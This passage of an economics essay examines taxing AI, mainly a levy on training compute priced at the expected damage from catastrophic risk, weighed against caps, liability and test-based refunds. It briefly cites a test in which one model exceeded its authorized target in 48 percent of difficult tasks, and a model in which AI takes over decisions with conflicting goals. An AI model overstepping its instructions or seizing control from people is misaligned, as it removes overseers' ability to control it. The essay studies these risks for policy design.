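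The formula still gives a rough size for a tax on companies' use of AI. Suppose everyone pays 30 percent tax on the last dollar they earn, works 0.3 percent more when their pay rises 1 percent, and sees the same percentage change in wage gaps. The rate is then about 0.07 × (earnings ÷ spending on AI) × the change in the gaps. The table uses invented figures for the last two factors, and negative rates are subsidies.

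| If AI use rises by 1%, wage gaps | Tax if earnings are 100 times AI spending | Tax if earnings are 20 times AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow by 0.005% | −3.5% | −0.7% |
| Stay the same | 0 | 0 |
| Widen by 0.005%, about the average for robots | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Widen by 0.02% | 13.8% | 2.8% |

AI's effect on wage gaps will probably grow as companies use more of it, so the levy rate need not fall as quickly as the change from the middle column to the right-hand column suggests. Without wage data, though, we can only guess whether AI widens or narrows those gaps.

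Costinot and Werning would apply such a tax only to companies, because companies' demand for workers sets wages. A household that uses a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay nothing. Korinek and Lockwood advise the reverse for raising revenue, so a legislature that wanted both revenue and narrower wage gaps might tax both households and companies.

### From using AI to training it

A compute levy would tax the training of models, but wages depend on how companies use them. Once a developer has trained a model and paid the levy, the levy doesn't change the cost of answering another question, so the most profitable price, which the developer will charge, is the same with or without it. A training levy can change wages only by making developers train fewer or smaller models, and even then companies could use older or foreign models.

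In their 2019 draft, Costinot and Werning found that unequal effects on wages add no reason to tax or subsidize innovation, as long as the government can tax the use of the new technology and sets that tax well. Suppose a better model cuts the cost of a machine translation from $10 to $8, and the government taxes each one at $2. The agency would still pay $10, so it would give translators the same 50 manuals at the same pay, and buyers would pay the same price. The treasury would collect $100 in new revenue per batch. There may be a better response, but this one leaves nobody worse off, so the government has no reason to prefer that the model had never been trained.

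The result is compatible with a levy on risk. Costinot and Werning say that other externalities may directly justify taxing innovation, and they argue only that inequality adds nothing to that tax. A government could therefore charge developers the full marginal damage of training and charge companies separately for AI's effect on wages.

It does require a government that taxes AI use well, and the best policy may be different if the government can't. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, study how to guide innovation towards better jobs. They find that an innovation is better for workers if it makes their work more valuable instead of replacing it. The affected workers' earnings and labour's share of the cost of the goods involved also matter. An earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), gives the example of intelligent assistants that make workers more productive.

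Steering does more good when the safety net is inefficient, because helping people after they lose income is then expensive. The 2019 result differs mainly in assuming that the government has already chosen the best income tax and the best tax on AI use. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, steering becomes more useful at first. Beyond some point it becomes less useful, and the government should rely more on redistribution. If machines can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, better jobs are no longer an effective way to support people.

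A training levy would be a poor tool even for a government that wants to steer innovation. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would pay the same levy whether the model helps nurses diagnose patients or replaces call-centre staff, and often the same model would do both. A subsidy for products that help nurses, or a tax on replacing call-centre staff, could treat the two uses differently.

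A levy on training compute is also a poor way to collect these taxes. If companies spend $5 billion on a model the size of Grok 4 and the best wage tax is 0.7 percent, the tax would raise $35 million. Collecting that sum during training would take 7 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would raise a 20-cent charge for catastrophic risk to 27 cents. If AI narrows wage gaps, the adjustment would instead lower the charge to 13 cents. A model that earned twice as much from the same training run would need twice the adjustment, but the developer wouldn't know its sales when the levy was due. The tax for lost customers would be even harder to collect during training. If the model automated a billion tasks like those in the layoff example, that tax would come to $31.5 billion, about 64 times what the model cost to train.

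The wage adjustment to a training levy should be zero if the government can tax companies' use of AI. If it can't, the adjustment could raise or lower the levy, and a legislator would need evidence on wages, not just layoffs, to know which. The case for a temporary surcharge would be strongest if the government could neither tax AI use nor quickly improve unemployment benefits, and AI models were about to lower the pay of many low-earning workers who are too old to retrain.

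## What a training run adds to catastrophic risk, in money

The 20-cent charge for catastrophic risk in these examples is invented. To base the charge on expected damage, a legislature would need to estimate how much one more training run raises the chance of a catastrophe and how much other people would lose if one happened.

Economists value deaths by what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life (VSL). American agencies use a VSL of about $10 million or more when they write safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At $10 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, or about 118 years of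 the country's output. A run that raised the chance of this by one in a million would do $3.4 billion of expected damage. The table converts this and some smaller risks into charges for a run the size of Grok 4, which cost about $490 million.

| Rise in the chance that all Americans die | Expected damage | Charge per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Compared with the cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $3.4 billion | $6.80 | 7 times |
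| One in 10 million | $340 million | 68 cents | 69% |
| One in 100 million | $34 million | 6.8 cents | 7% |
| One in a billion | $3.4 million | 0.7 cents | 0.7% |

The invented 20-cent charge corresponds to a risk of about one in 34 million. These charges are based on American deaths only, and on the assumption that harm rises in proportion to compute.

Grok 4 is still the largest known training run that Epoch AI lists. The most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A levy of 7 percent of that cost would therefore be a minor expense for a frontier developer, while a levy of seven times the cost would stop most runs. Epoch AI converts operations into chip-hours using a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A chip that averages 40 percent of that speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸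 operations an hour, so the levy would be about 10 cents an hour at the lower risk and $9.70 at the higher one. The richest developers might survive even the higher levy. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although that paid for much more than one training run.

Most disasters would kill far fewer people than extinction would. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, a loss of $13 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million, and lost output added roughly another $1 trillion. A run that raised the chance of a similar pandemic by one in 10,000 would therefore do about $1.4 billion of expected damage. A full estimate would add up the expected damage from every kind of disaster the run makes more likely. A small rise in the chance of a pandemic might add more to that total than a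 tiny rise in the chance of extinction.

The levy should leave out any loss that the developer already bears. Suppose a catastrophe that killed every American would also destroy a developer worth $1 trillion and kill its 5,000 employees. If a training run raises the chance of that catastrophe by one in a million, the developer's own expected loss is about $1 million, compared with $3.4 billion for everyone else. The deduction is negligible for the worst disasters but can be large for smaller ones. If a model helped criminals do $10 billion of damage and a court made its developer pay $6 billion, the levy should cover only the other $4 billion.

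### How much to spend on safety

Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies how much income a society should give up to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He notes that Americans cut back economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right response to Covid. An earlier study he wrote with two colleagues found that avoiding the pandemic would have been worth 28 percent of GDP, based on an early estimate that it would kill 0.44 percent of people.

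In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety, and then faces a single risk of extinction. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them as much good if they consumed it. This gives:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is at least 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

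The full model gives much larger figures. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best spending is 8.3 percent of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk between zero and 2 percent and most other inputs over similarly wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and hard to reduce. None of these results includes any value for future generations.

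These figures are levels of spending, and one percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. They can't be turned into a charge per FLOP because Jones doesn't estimate how much of the risk comes from one more training run. The best level of spending and the best levy can also move in opposite directions. If safety research achieved nothing, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, but a run that raised the risk by one in a million would still do $3.4 billion of damage. If safety research worked well, a government should spend more on it and might then be able to charge less for training. For example, if the baseline programme cut the risk from each run by a third, as it cuts the total risk, the $6.80 charge would fall to about $4.50.

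Jones ends by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. There is no reason to expect a levy's revenue to match the amount worth spending on that research. With a levy of $3.4 billion per run, 85 runs a year the size of Grok 4 would raise about $290 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. At $34 million per run, raising that much would take 8,500 runs. If safety research is worth $290 billion a year, a government should fund it even if a levy raises less.

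Jones's method of valuing lives is still useful for a levy. A 40-year-old who dies in ten years loses about 30 years of life, rather than the 40 lost by dying now, and people also care somewhat less about later losses. Jones therefore lowers the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. If the catastrophe came ten years after the training run, this would reduce the damage from $3.4 billion to about $2.3 billion.

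### How much risk would be worth taking

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares a future without transformative AI to one with it, where transformative AI means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In the paper's baseline, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without transformative AI and 30 percent with it. But AI also takes over the main decisions, and there is some chance that its goals conflict with human welfare and everyone dies at once. A planner who wanted the best for humanity would choose transformative AI only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28 percent.

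That ceiling depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner assume that people discount future wellbeing by 3 percent a year and have a risk aversion of 1.5. When risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing approaches a maximum as people get richer, so even enormous growth is worth only a limited amount. The ceiling rises to 45 percent if risk aversion is exactly 1, because wellbeing then has no maximum, and falls to about 0.001 percent if risk aversion is 2.

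The ceiling depends just as much on the assumed minimum consumption at which life is barely better than death. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This would already give them about 99.5 percent of the greatest possible wellbeing, so even unlimited wealth could not justify a risk of half a percent. If people consumed only 100 times the minimum, the same formula would put the ceiling at about 6 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a government should accept.

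Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI completely safe. They use a risk aversion of 1 here, which makes the sums smaller. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, and a further 1 percent chance that AI that starts out safe causes extinction 50 years later because it can't correct its goals. The planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the figure is about 25 percent. These figures value a guarantee of safety, which nobody can provide. Like Jones's result, they concern the total risk, so they can't be used as a tax rate.

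The planner in this model cares about everyone, but a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the real decisions. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to gamble with extinction, or that competition will push them into it. If so, the fact that developers would also die in a catastrophe does little to protect anyone else.

### From total risk to the effect of one run

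Estimates of the total risk from AI are easy to find. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, and Growiec and Prettner collect figures from forecasters and prominent individuals.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | About 3% by 2100 |
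| AI researchers in the survey | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | About 10% by 2100 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | Above 95% |

The highest estimate is nearly 10,000 times the lowest. Some of this spread arises because not all the estimates refer to literal extinction or cover the same period. Incentives may also distort the figures, since Metaculus users face no penalty for wrongly predicting survival if nobody is left to score the forecast.

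A levy should reflect how much the risk would change if a developer trained one fewer model, and even an agreed figure for the total risk would not show that. Dividing the total by the number of runs gives only an average. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. If the total risk were 5 percent and 200 models shared it equally, each would add a one-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe and $850 billion of expected damage, more than 1,700 times what Grok 4 cost. But most runs might add almost nothing, while one that gave a model a dangerous new ability might add a great deal.

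The effect of a run also depends on why the risk exists. Growiec and Prettner divide the total into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start and that, if not, it later fails to correct them. They give two invented combinations as illustrations. If each probability is 50 percent, the total risk is about 19 percent. If AI is certain to arrive and the other probabilities are 30, 30 and 50 percent, the total is about 20 percent. Suppose a run could raise the probability that transformative AI arrives by one in a million. This would do about $1.3 billion of damage in the first case and none in the second, because there AI is already certain to arrive. Two experts with almost the same estimate of total risk could therefore disagree completely about the levy.

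If one developer didn't train a model, a rival would often train a similar one soon after. Suppose that a run brings forward a one-in-a-million risk by three months. If the catastrophe happens, each victim loses three months of life because of the run, out of perhaps 40 remaining years, or about 0.6 percent of the full loss. The damage from the run is about $21 million instead of $3.4 billion, plus the value of any safety work that people could have done in those three months. A levy on every developer would discourage the rival too, so it could prevent much more damage. If the levy covered only one country, foreign developers could still train a similar model.

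A new run might reduce some risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while its successor did so in none of the cases. But the newer model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so it may be less likely to cause harm on its own and more useful to someone who wants to cause it. Neither result shows how much the chance of a catastrophe changed.

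Forecasters could help more if researchers asked them how a change in training would affect the risk of catastrophe, instead of asking for the total risk. Nobody can directly judge a difference of one in a million, but forecasters might be able to judge the effect of a large cut in training by every developer. Suppose they expected that cutting frontier training by a tenth for five years would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.99 percent. That reduction would be worth $340 billion in American lives. If the cut removed as much computing as 100 runs the size of Grok 4, each of those runs would account for $3.4 billion. These forecasts would still be guesses, but unlike forecasts of total risk, they would estimate the damage from additional training.

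A legislator who remained unsure would have to average the possible levels of damage, weighted by likelihood. If a risk of one in a million and a risk of one in 100 million seem equally likely, the expected damage is about $1.7 billion, or $3.43 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is half the charge for the higher risk and 50 times that for the lower one, so the highest estimates largely determine the rate. Even a 1 percent chance that the risk is one in 10,000 would justify a charge of $6.80 by itself. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the levy depend on the possibilities with the least evidence. A legislator should ask what supports a high estimate before giving it even 1 percent of the weight.

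### Losses too large to add up

Nobody could pay $3.4 quadrillion to save 340 million people, so the figure only makes sense when multiplied by a small probability. To avoid a one-in-a-million risk, each American would pay $10, which most could afford. For a 1 percent risk, the same method gives $100,000 each, which is more than the country produces per person in a year, and for a 10 percent risk it gives $1 million each.

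People can't pay such sums, and each dollar they give up hurts more than the last. In Jones's baseline, the exact solution for the best level of safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP. A shortcut that ignores both this rising burden and the falling returns to safety spending gives 40 percent.

This is less of a problem for a levy, because one run probably changes the risk by very little. But the total risk can affect the value of that small change. In Jones's baseline, people who already spend 15.8 percent of their income on safety would pay about 29 percent less for the next small cut in risk than if they had spent nothing. That would lower a charge of $6.80 to about $4.80, even though the run is just as dangerous.

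The usual value of a life may also be too low for extinction. It is based on what people will pay to avoid risks to their own lives, when their families and countries would survive. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity should be more cautious about extinction than people are about their own deaths, because after an individual death others can still have children. Valuing 340 million lives separately and adding them up to $3.4 quadrillion leaves out this difference and the loss of everyone who would have been born later. A legislator can defend $10 million a life as a starting point for valuing a small change in risk, but it would be a mistake to treat the total as the value of the country.

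### Benefits to other people

Unpaid benefits to outsiders count as negative damage, and Albrecht thinks they might be large enough to turn the levy into a subsidy. He compares AI to steam and electricity, whose suppliers didn't earn the full value of the inventions they made possible. But he concedes that chips may be getting better mainly because of what Nvidia learns from making them, in which case Nvidia already has a reason to invest. He also doubts that a government would know how to design the subsidy.

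The most visible benefit is lower prices. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Users keep much of this gain, so a developer deciding whether to train a better model may count only part of its value. But some of the developer's revenue comes from customers who leave its rivals. Suppose a new model the size of Grok 4 gives users $800 million more than they pay for it and costs rivals $300 million in profit. The net benefit to outsiders is $500 million, or $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the run raised the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, the charge per 10¹⁸ FLOP would fall from $6.80 to $5.80. If it raised the risk by only one in 100 million, the government should pay the developer about 93 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

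Medical gains could matter even more. A one-in-a-million chance that all Americans die means 340 expected deaths, so a run that saved 340 lives at no charge would cancel it. If a model helps researchers find a treatment three months sooner, and the treatment saves 1,000 Americans a year, that saves 250 lives, worth $2.5 billion. In an earlier paper, Jones found that relatively large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces death rates.

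Not all of that $2.5 billion should come off the levy. Patients and insurers pay for treatments, and drug companies pay for AI, so the developer already receives some of the value. An older model might have found the treatment just as quickly. And if a rival would have trained a similar model anyway, the training run brought both the medical benefit and the risk of catastrophe only slightly sooner. An economist who counts all of one but only three months of the other will get the wrong rate.

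Basic science is a clearer case, because anyone can use a published result for free. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Some of these results may eventually be worth a great deal to people who never pay OpenAI, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate that value in dollars per FLOP.

AI could also reduce other threats to humanity, for example by designing vaccines. Growiec and Prettner reply that it could also design deadly pathogens, and that the total risk from AI appears far larger than the other risks it might reduce. They estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if natural disasters were the only threat. This comparison of total risks helps decide whether the world should build transformative AI at all. Setting a levy requires comparing how much one run adds to the risk from AI with how much it reduces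 other risks.

Some training runs teach people how to make later models safer. If the lessons from one run reduced the risk from later models by one in a million, they would be worth $3.4 billion. This knowledge is scarce, since only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, according to a study that Growiec and Prettner cite. But developers also learn from each other how to make models more powerful, which adds to the damage if it helps a less careful developer build a dangerous model sooner. Albrecht counts what developers learn from each other as a benefit, which it usually is for ordinary products.

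A discount on every training run would reward developers whether or not they shared anything useful. A government could instead charge for the full risk and pay separately for published safety research, so a developer that kept its findings secret would receive nothing for them.

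## When a charge per unit of compute misses the harm

A charge of 20 cents or $6.80 per 10¹⁸ FLOP equals marginal damage only if every unit of frontier training compute does the same harm. Compute is attractive to tax because officials can count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a developer can estimate the compute before training the model. But the report advises against relying on compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use the model.

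### Two developers, one rate

Suppose two developers each plan a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One will let anyone download the finished model, so criminals could strip out its safeguards. The other will keep the model on its own computers and refuse requests for help with weapons. Suppose also that the expected harm is $180 million from the open model and $20 million from the guarded one. A levy set at the average harm, 20 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, would charge each developer $100 million.

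The open developer expects to earn $150 million more than the run costs, so it pays the levy and trains. The guarded developer expects only $50 million and cancels its run. If these profits are the whole benefit, the open run does $30 million more harm than good, and the cancelled run would have produced a net benefit of $30 million. With no levy, both runs would have gone ahead and their total gains would have equalled their total harm, so the levy leaves the world $30 million worse off. If the profits were swapped, the same levy would stop only the open run and leave the world $130 million better off.

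The best single rate usually differs from the average harm. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) cites Peter Diamond's 1973 result that each person's harm should count in proportion to how strongly that person responds to the tax. The open model causes 36 cents of harm per 10¹⁸ FLOP and the guarded one 4 cents. The best rate is 28 cents if the open developer cuts its training three times as much as the guarded one when the rate rises, and 12 cents if the guarded developer cuts three times as much as the open one.

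Harm can also depend on who reaches a new ability first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms, where the risk of disaster depends only on the more capable firm and how far it has gone beyond what is safe. The second firm can train a model of the same size without adding risk until it overtakes the first. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar objection to Sammet and Wale's proposed tax on a model's size and training data, which together largely determine its training compute. The reader suggested charging only models at least, say, 30 percent as large as the most advanced one. That would spare many followers, but a follower close behind may still do harm by making the leader hurry.

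Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this rivalry could matter in an invented scenario. Three labs race to build AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds and hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. A levy equal to the expected damage to rival labs would make each lab account for all the danger it adds. Each would then cut capability research from 50 to 3.1 percent of its compute, and the risk would fall to 33 percent. A common limit chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff would reduce the risk to 6 percent, because it would also stop them from racing for the prize. These figures leave out losses to people outside the labs, so a levy that covered the whole public would be higher and could slow the labs further.

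### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would owe $100 million at 20 cents. A year later, a model with the same abilities would owe $33 million at the slower rate of progress and $1.7 million at the faster. At the faster rate, its training would also fall below the thresholds in both the European and Californian laws.

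The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress may overstate how soon a small laboratory could train a dangerous model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on scale. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers have seen progress closer to that of hardware alone.

Developers can also use compute after training, for example by letting a model attempt a problem many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. At 20 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the levy would fall from $20 million to $200,000, or to nothing if the government exempted small runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose,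 typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. Yet fine-tuning can change what a model will do.

A levy would encourage developers to use all these methods. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports had this effect on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models matched the leading ones at a fraction of the training cost. They welcome the efficiency because it saves energy. But it is a problem for a levy on catastrophic risk, because training compute could fall by half while dangerous abilities hardly fell.

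A government could raise the rate each year to keep up, but an automatic rise of 3- to 60-fold would be a mistake, because an ability that was new and dangerous last year may do less harm once defenders have it too. The rate should follow the harm that a unit of compute can do now, and someone would have to re-estimate that harm every year.

### Training that moves abroad

A national levy also misses the harm if training moves to a country without one. Suppose American developers train 100 fewer units because of the levy and foreign developers train 60 more. Each unit given up at home prevents 20 cents of harm but adds 12 cents abroad. If the United States counts harm worldwide, its best rate is 8 cents per unit. If foreign developers do twice as much harm per unit, the added harm abroad is 24 cents, more than the 20 cents prevented at home, and the levy makes the world less safe.

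The 60 units are invented, and rivals might not train more at all. In Gan's scenario, when one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, however, rivals can respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

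Collecting the levy when a developer sells a model would make it harder to avoid by training abroad. The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, observes that officials who find a model in use can ask whether anyone paid tax on its training. A country could block sales of a model until its developer had paid, wherever the training took place. If the United States did this, a developer that wanted American customers would gain little by leaving. But the rule wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government trained for its own army.

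Bornstein and Bedi note that the European Union, China and California give companies free permits to emit carbon so that they don't leave. A levy could similarly discourage developers from moving by exempting the first part of every training run and charging the full rate on the rest. A developer would owe less, and so gain less by moving, but would still pay the full rate on the last unit of compute.

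### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A regulator may think an AI model is dangerous while its developer sincerely believes it is safe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer can first test its product on a limited number of users, which may show how much harm the product does. The developer then releases it to everyone or withdraws it.

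Suppose a developer would earn $300 million by releasing a product. The regulator thinks the product has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. The developer puts the chance at 0.1 percent. If the government charges for damage only after it happens, the developer expects to pay $100 million and releases the product. If the government charges the regulator's estimate of $1 billion in advance, the developer holds the product back.

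Even if the government charges a developer in advance for expected harm, the developer may test more than the regulator thinks is worthwhile. Suppose each additional 1,000 testers cause $1 million in expected harm, for which the developer pays, and raise the chance of learning whether the product is safe by one percentage point. The regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer will be good news worth $300 million, so it values another 1,000 testers at $600,000, less than the harm they cause. The developer thinks the chance of good news is 90 percent, so it values them at $2.7 million and keeps recruiting.

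A charge above $2.7 million would stop this developer, but it would be too high for one that shared the regulator's doubts. The regulator can't observe what a developer believes, and optimists have a reason to pose as pessimists, who pay less. The best single tax rate is set for a mix of optimists and pessimists, so some developers test too much and others too little.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. If the risk seems low, the regulator approves the release at once. If it seems high, the regulator permits a test with a limit on the number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will test up to the limit. In the model, this rule gives the best possible outcome even if the developer couldn't pay for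 all the damage. A tax could achieve the same outcome if it took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit, so only a flat-rate tax fails.

This objection to a training levy is weaker than it first appears. A developer owes the levy whether or not it agrees with the regulator's estimate. Outside the testing stage, its beliefs matter only because it would suffer some of the harm itself, and in a large country that share is tiny. The two-stage rule also depends on being able to undo a release. A regulator can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and it may learn too late that a model was dangerous to test. A rule about training would have to apply before the model was tested or released.

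### A price or a limit

A government could cap the amount of training instead of charging for it. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods in 1974. The methods would give the same result if the government knew everything, but they differ when firms know something about their own costs that the government doesn't.

Suppose a regulator expects the 50th training run of the year to be worth $100 million to its developer and each further run to be worth $2 million less. To limit training to 50 runs, it can charge a levy of $100 million a run or set a cap of 50. If every run turns out to be worth $20 million more than the regulator expected, developers will do 60 runs under the levy but still only 50 under the cap.

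| Harm from each further run | Best number of runs | Loss with the levy | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $100 million | 60 | None | $100 million |
| $100 million for the 50th, then $8 million more each time | 52 | $320 million | $20 million |

The cap is better when the harm from each additional run rises steeply, because allowing even a few runs too many does a lot of harm. The levy is better when that harm rises slowly, because developers can respond to what they know. Weitzman's dividing line is where the harm from an additional run rises as fast as its value falls, which here is $2 million per run.

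Even if a disaster becomes likely once models pass some level of ability, that doesn't necessarily favour a cap over a levy, because nobody knows where that level is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, each run has the same chance of crossing it, so expected harm rises steadily instead of jumping. Uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't favour either method, because a mistaken estimate makes both wrong by the same amount.

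A stronger reason for a cap is that the same discovery may make models both more profitable and more dangerous. If each run is worth $20 million more than expected and also does $20 million more harm, the best number of runs is still 50. The cap is then right, while the levy allows ten too many. This combination seems likely, because an AI that can find flaws in software is valuable to both security firms and criminals.

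Kang reaches a similar conclusion by planning for the worst case. If a regulator knows the average harm but not who causes it, the safest policy is to limit how much each user can use. A uniform tax set at the average harm is better only if the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per unit. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses the same worst-case approach and recommends a cap on how fast anyone can scale up a technology. Both results depend on giving the worst case priority over what is likely.

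The choice between a tax and a limit may matter less than having a policy at all. Most studies of greenhouse gases had favoured taxes. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer 2003) found that the possibility of a climate catastrophe did not reverse this, as some economists had worried it would. The two methods never differed by more than 10 percent, and either was far better than doing nothing.

A levy can also work partly like a cap if its rate rises. In the second row of the table, a charge of $100 million for the 50th run, rising by $8 million with each later run, would lead developers to train 52 models. Thezvi similarly wants a tax that rises faster than the size of the run. Sammet and Wale warn that such a tax requires knowing where the danger begins. Suppose a $1 trillion fee makes a dangerous model unaffordable, and a better method then halves the size of the run needed to train it.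 A fee proportional to size would still be $500 billion, but a steeply rising one might fall to $1 million.

### Making developers pay afterwards

Liability makes a developer pay for harm that a court finds it has caused, so compute isn't needed as a proxy for harm. The open developer in the first example would expect to pay more than the guarded one, and either could save money by adding safeguards. Liability is probably better than a levy on compute for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud, but it is harder to use if victims can't show which model was responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, comes late or is difficult to trace.

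Liability cannot make a developer pay in full for the largest harms, because they would bankrupt it, and after an extinction there would be no court to sue in. Suppose a training run raises the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by one in 10,000, which adds about $1.4 billion in expected damage. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so it expects to pay no more than $100 million. A developer worth $10 billion expects to pay no more than $1 million. Liability therefore gives small companies the weakest incentive to avoid harm, although their models could be just as dangerous.

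A government could require developers to buy insurance, and insurers might then insist on safeguards before a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that this could raise the minimum standard, but that much depends on the underlying liability law. It also observes that many developers probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare, enormous claim. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that the government returns with interest if a model causes no safety problems within a set period. Insurance and deposits both secure only the money that someone puts up in advance. A levy can account for a disaster of any size, because the government collects the expected damage, which is much smaller than the full damage, while the developer can still pay.

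### Varying the rate with safety tests

Supporters of compute-based rules know that compute is an indirect measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as practical because governments can act on it before a model exists, and argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly. It rejects safety tests as the main threshold because no set of tests covers every danger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about this and raises the possibility of combining compute with test results.

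A levy could combine them through a refund. The government would collect 36 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP during training, or $180 million from each of the two developers. It would return $160 million to a developer whose model passed independent tests and stayed on guarded computers. With the original profits, the guarded developer would now train and the open one would not, which is the right result in both cases. The open developer could still train if it found a way to earn the refund. It would have a reason to spend up to $130 million on doing so, because the run would earn that much after the remaining $20 million of levy.

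The refund should reward test results rather than safety spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) argues that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself make models more capable. Developers may also use better safety as a reason to go faster. In Gan's racing scenario, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute leads labs to raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent. Some charge on compute should therefore remain even for a developer that passes every test.

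Some of the necessary testing may soon be in place. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord under which each is asked to appoint an outside auditor or evaluator. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties, sets no limit on speed and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A tax office would need to see those results and to have auditors that the developers couldn't choose for their leniency.

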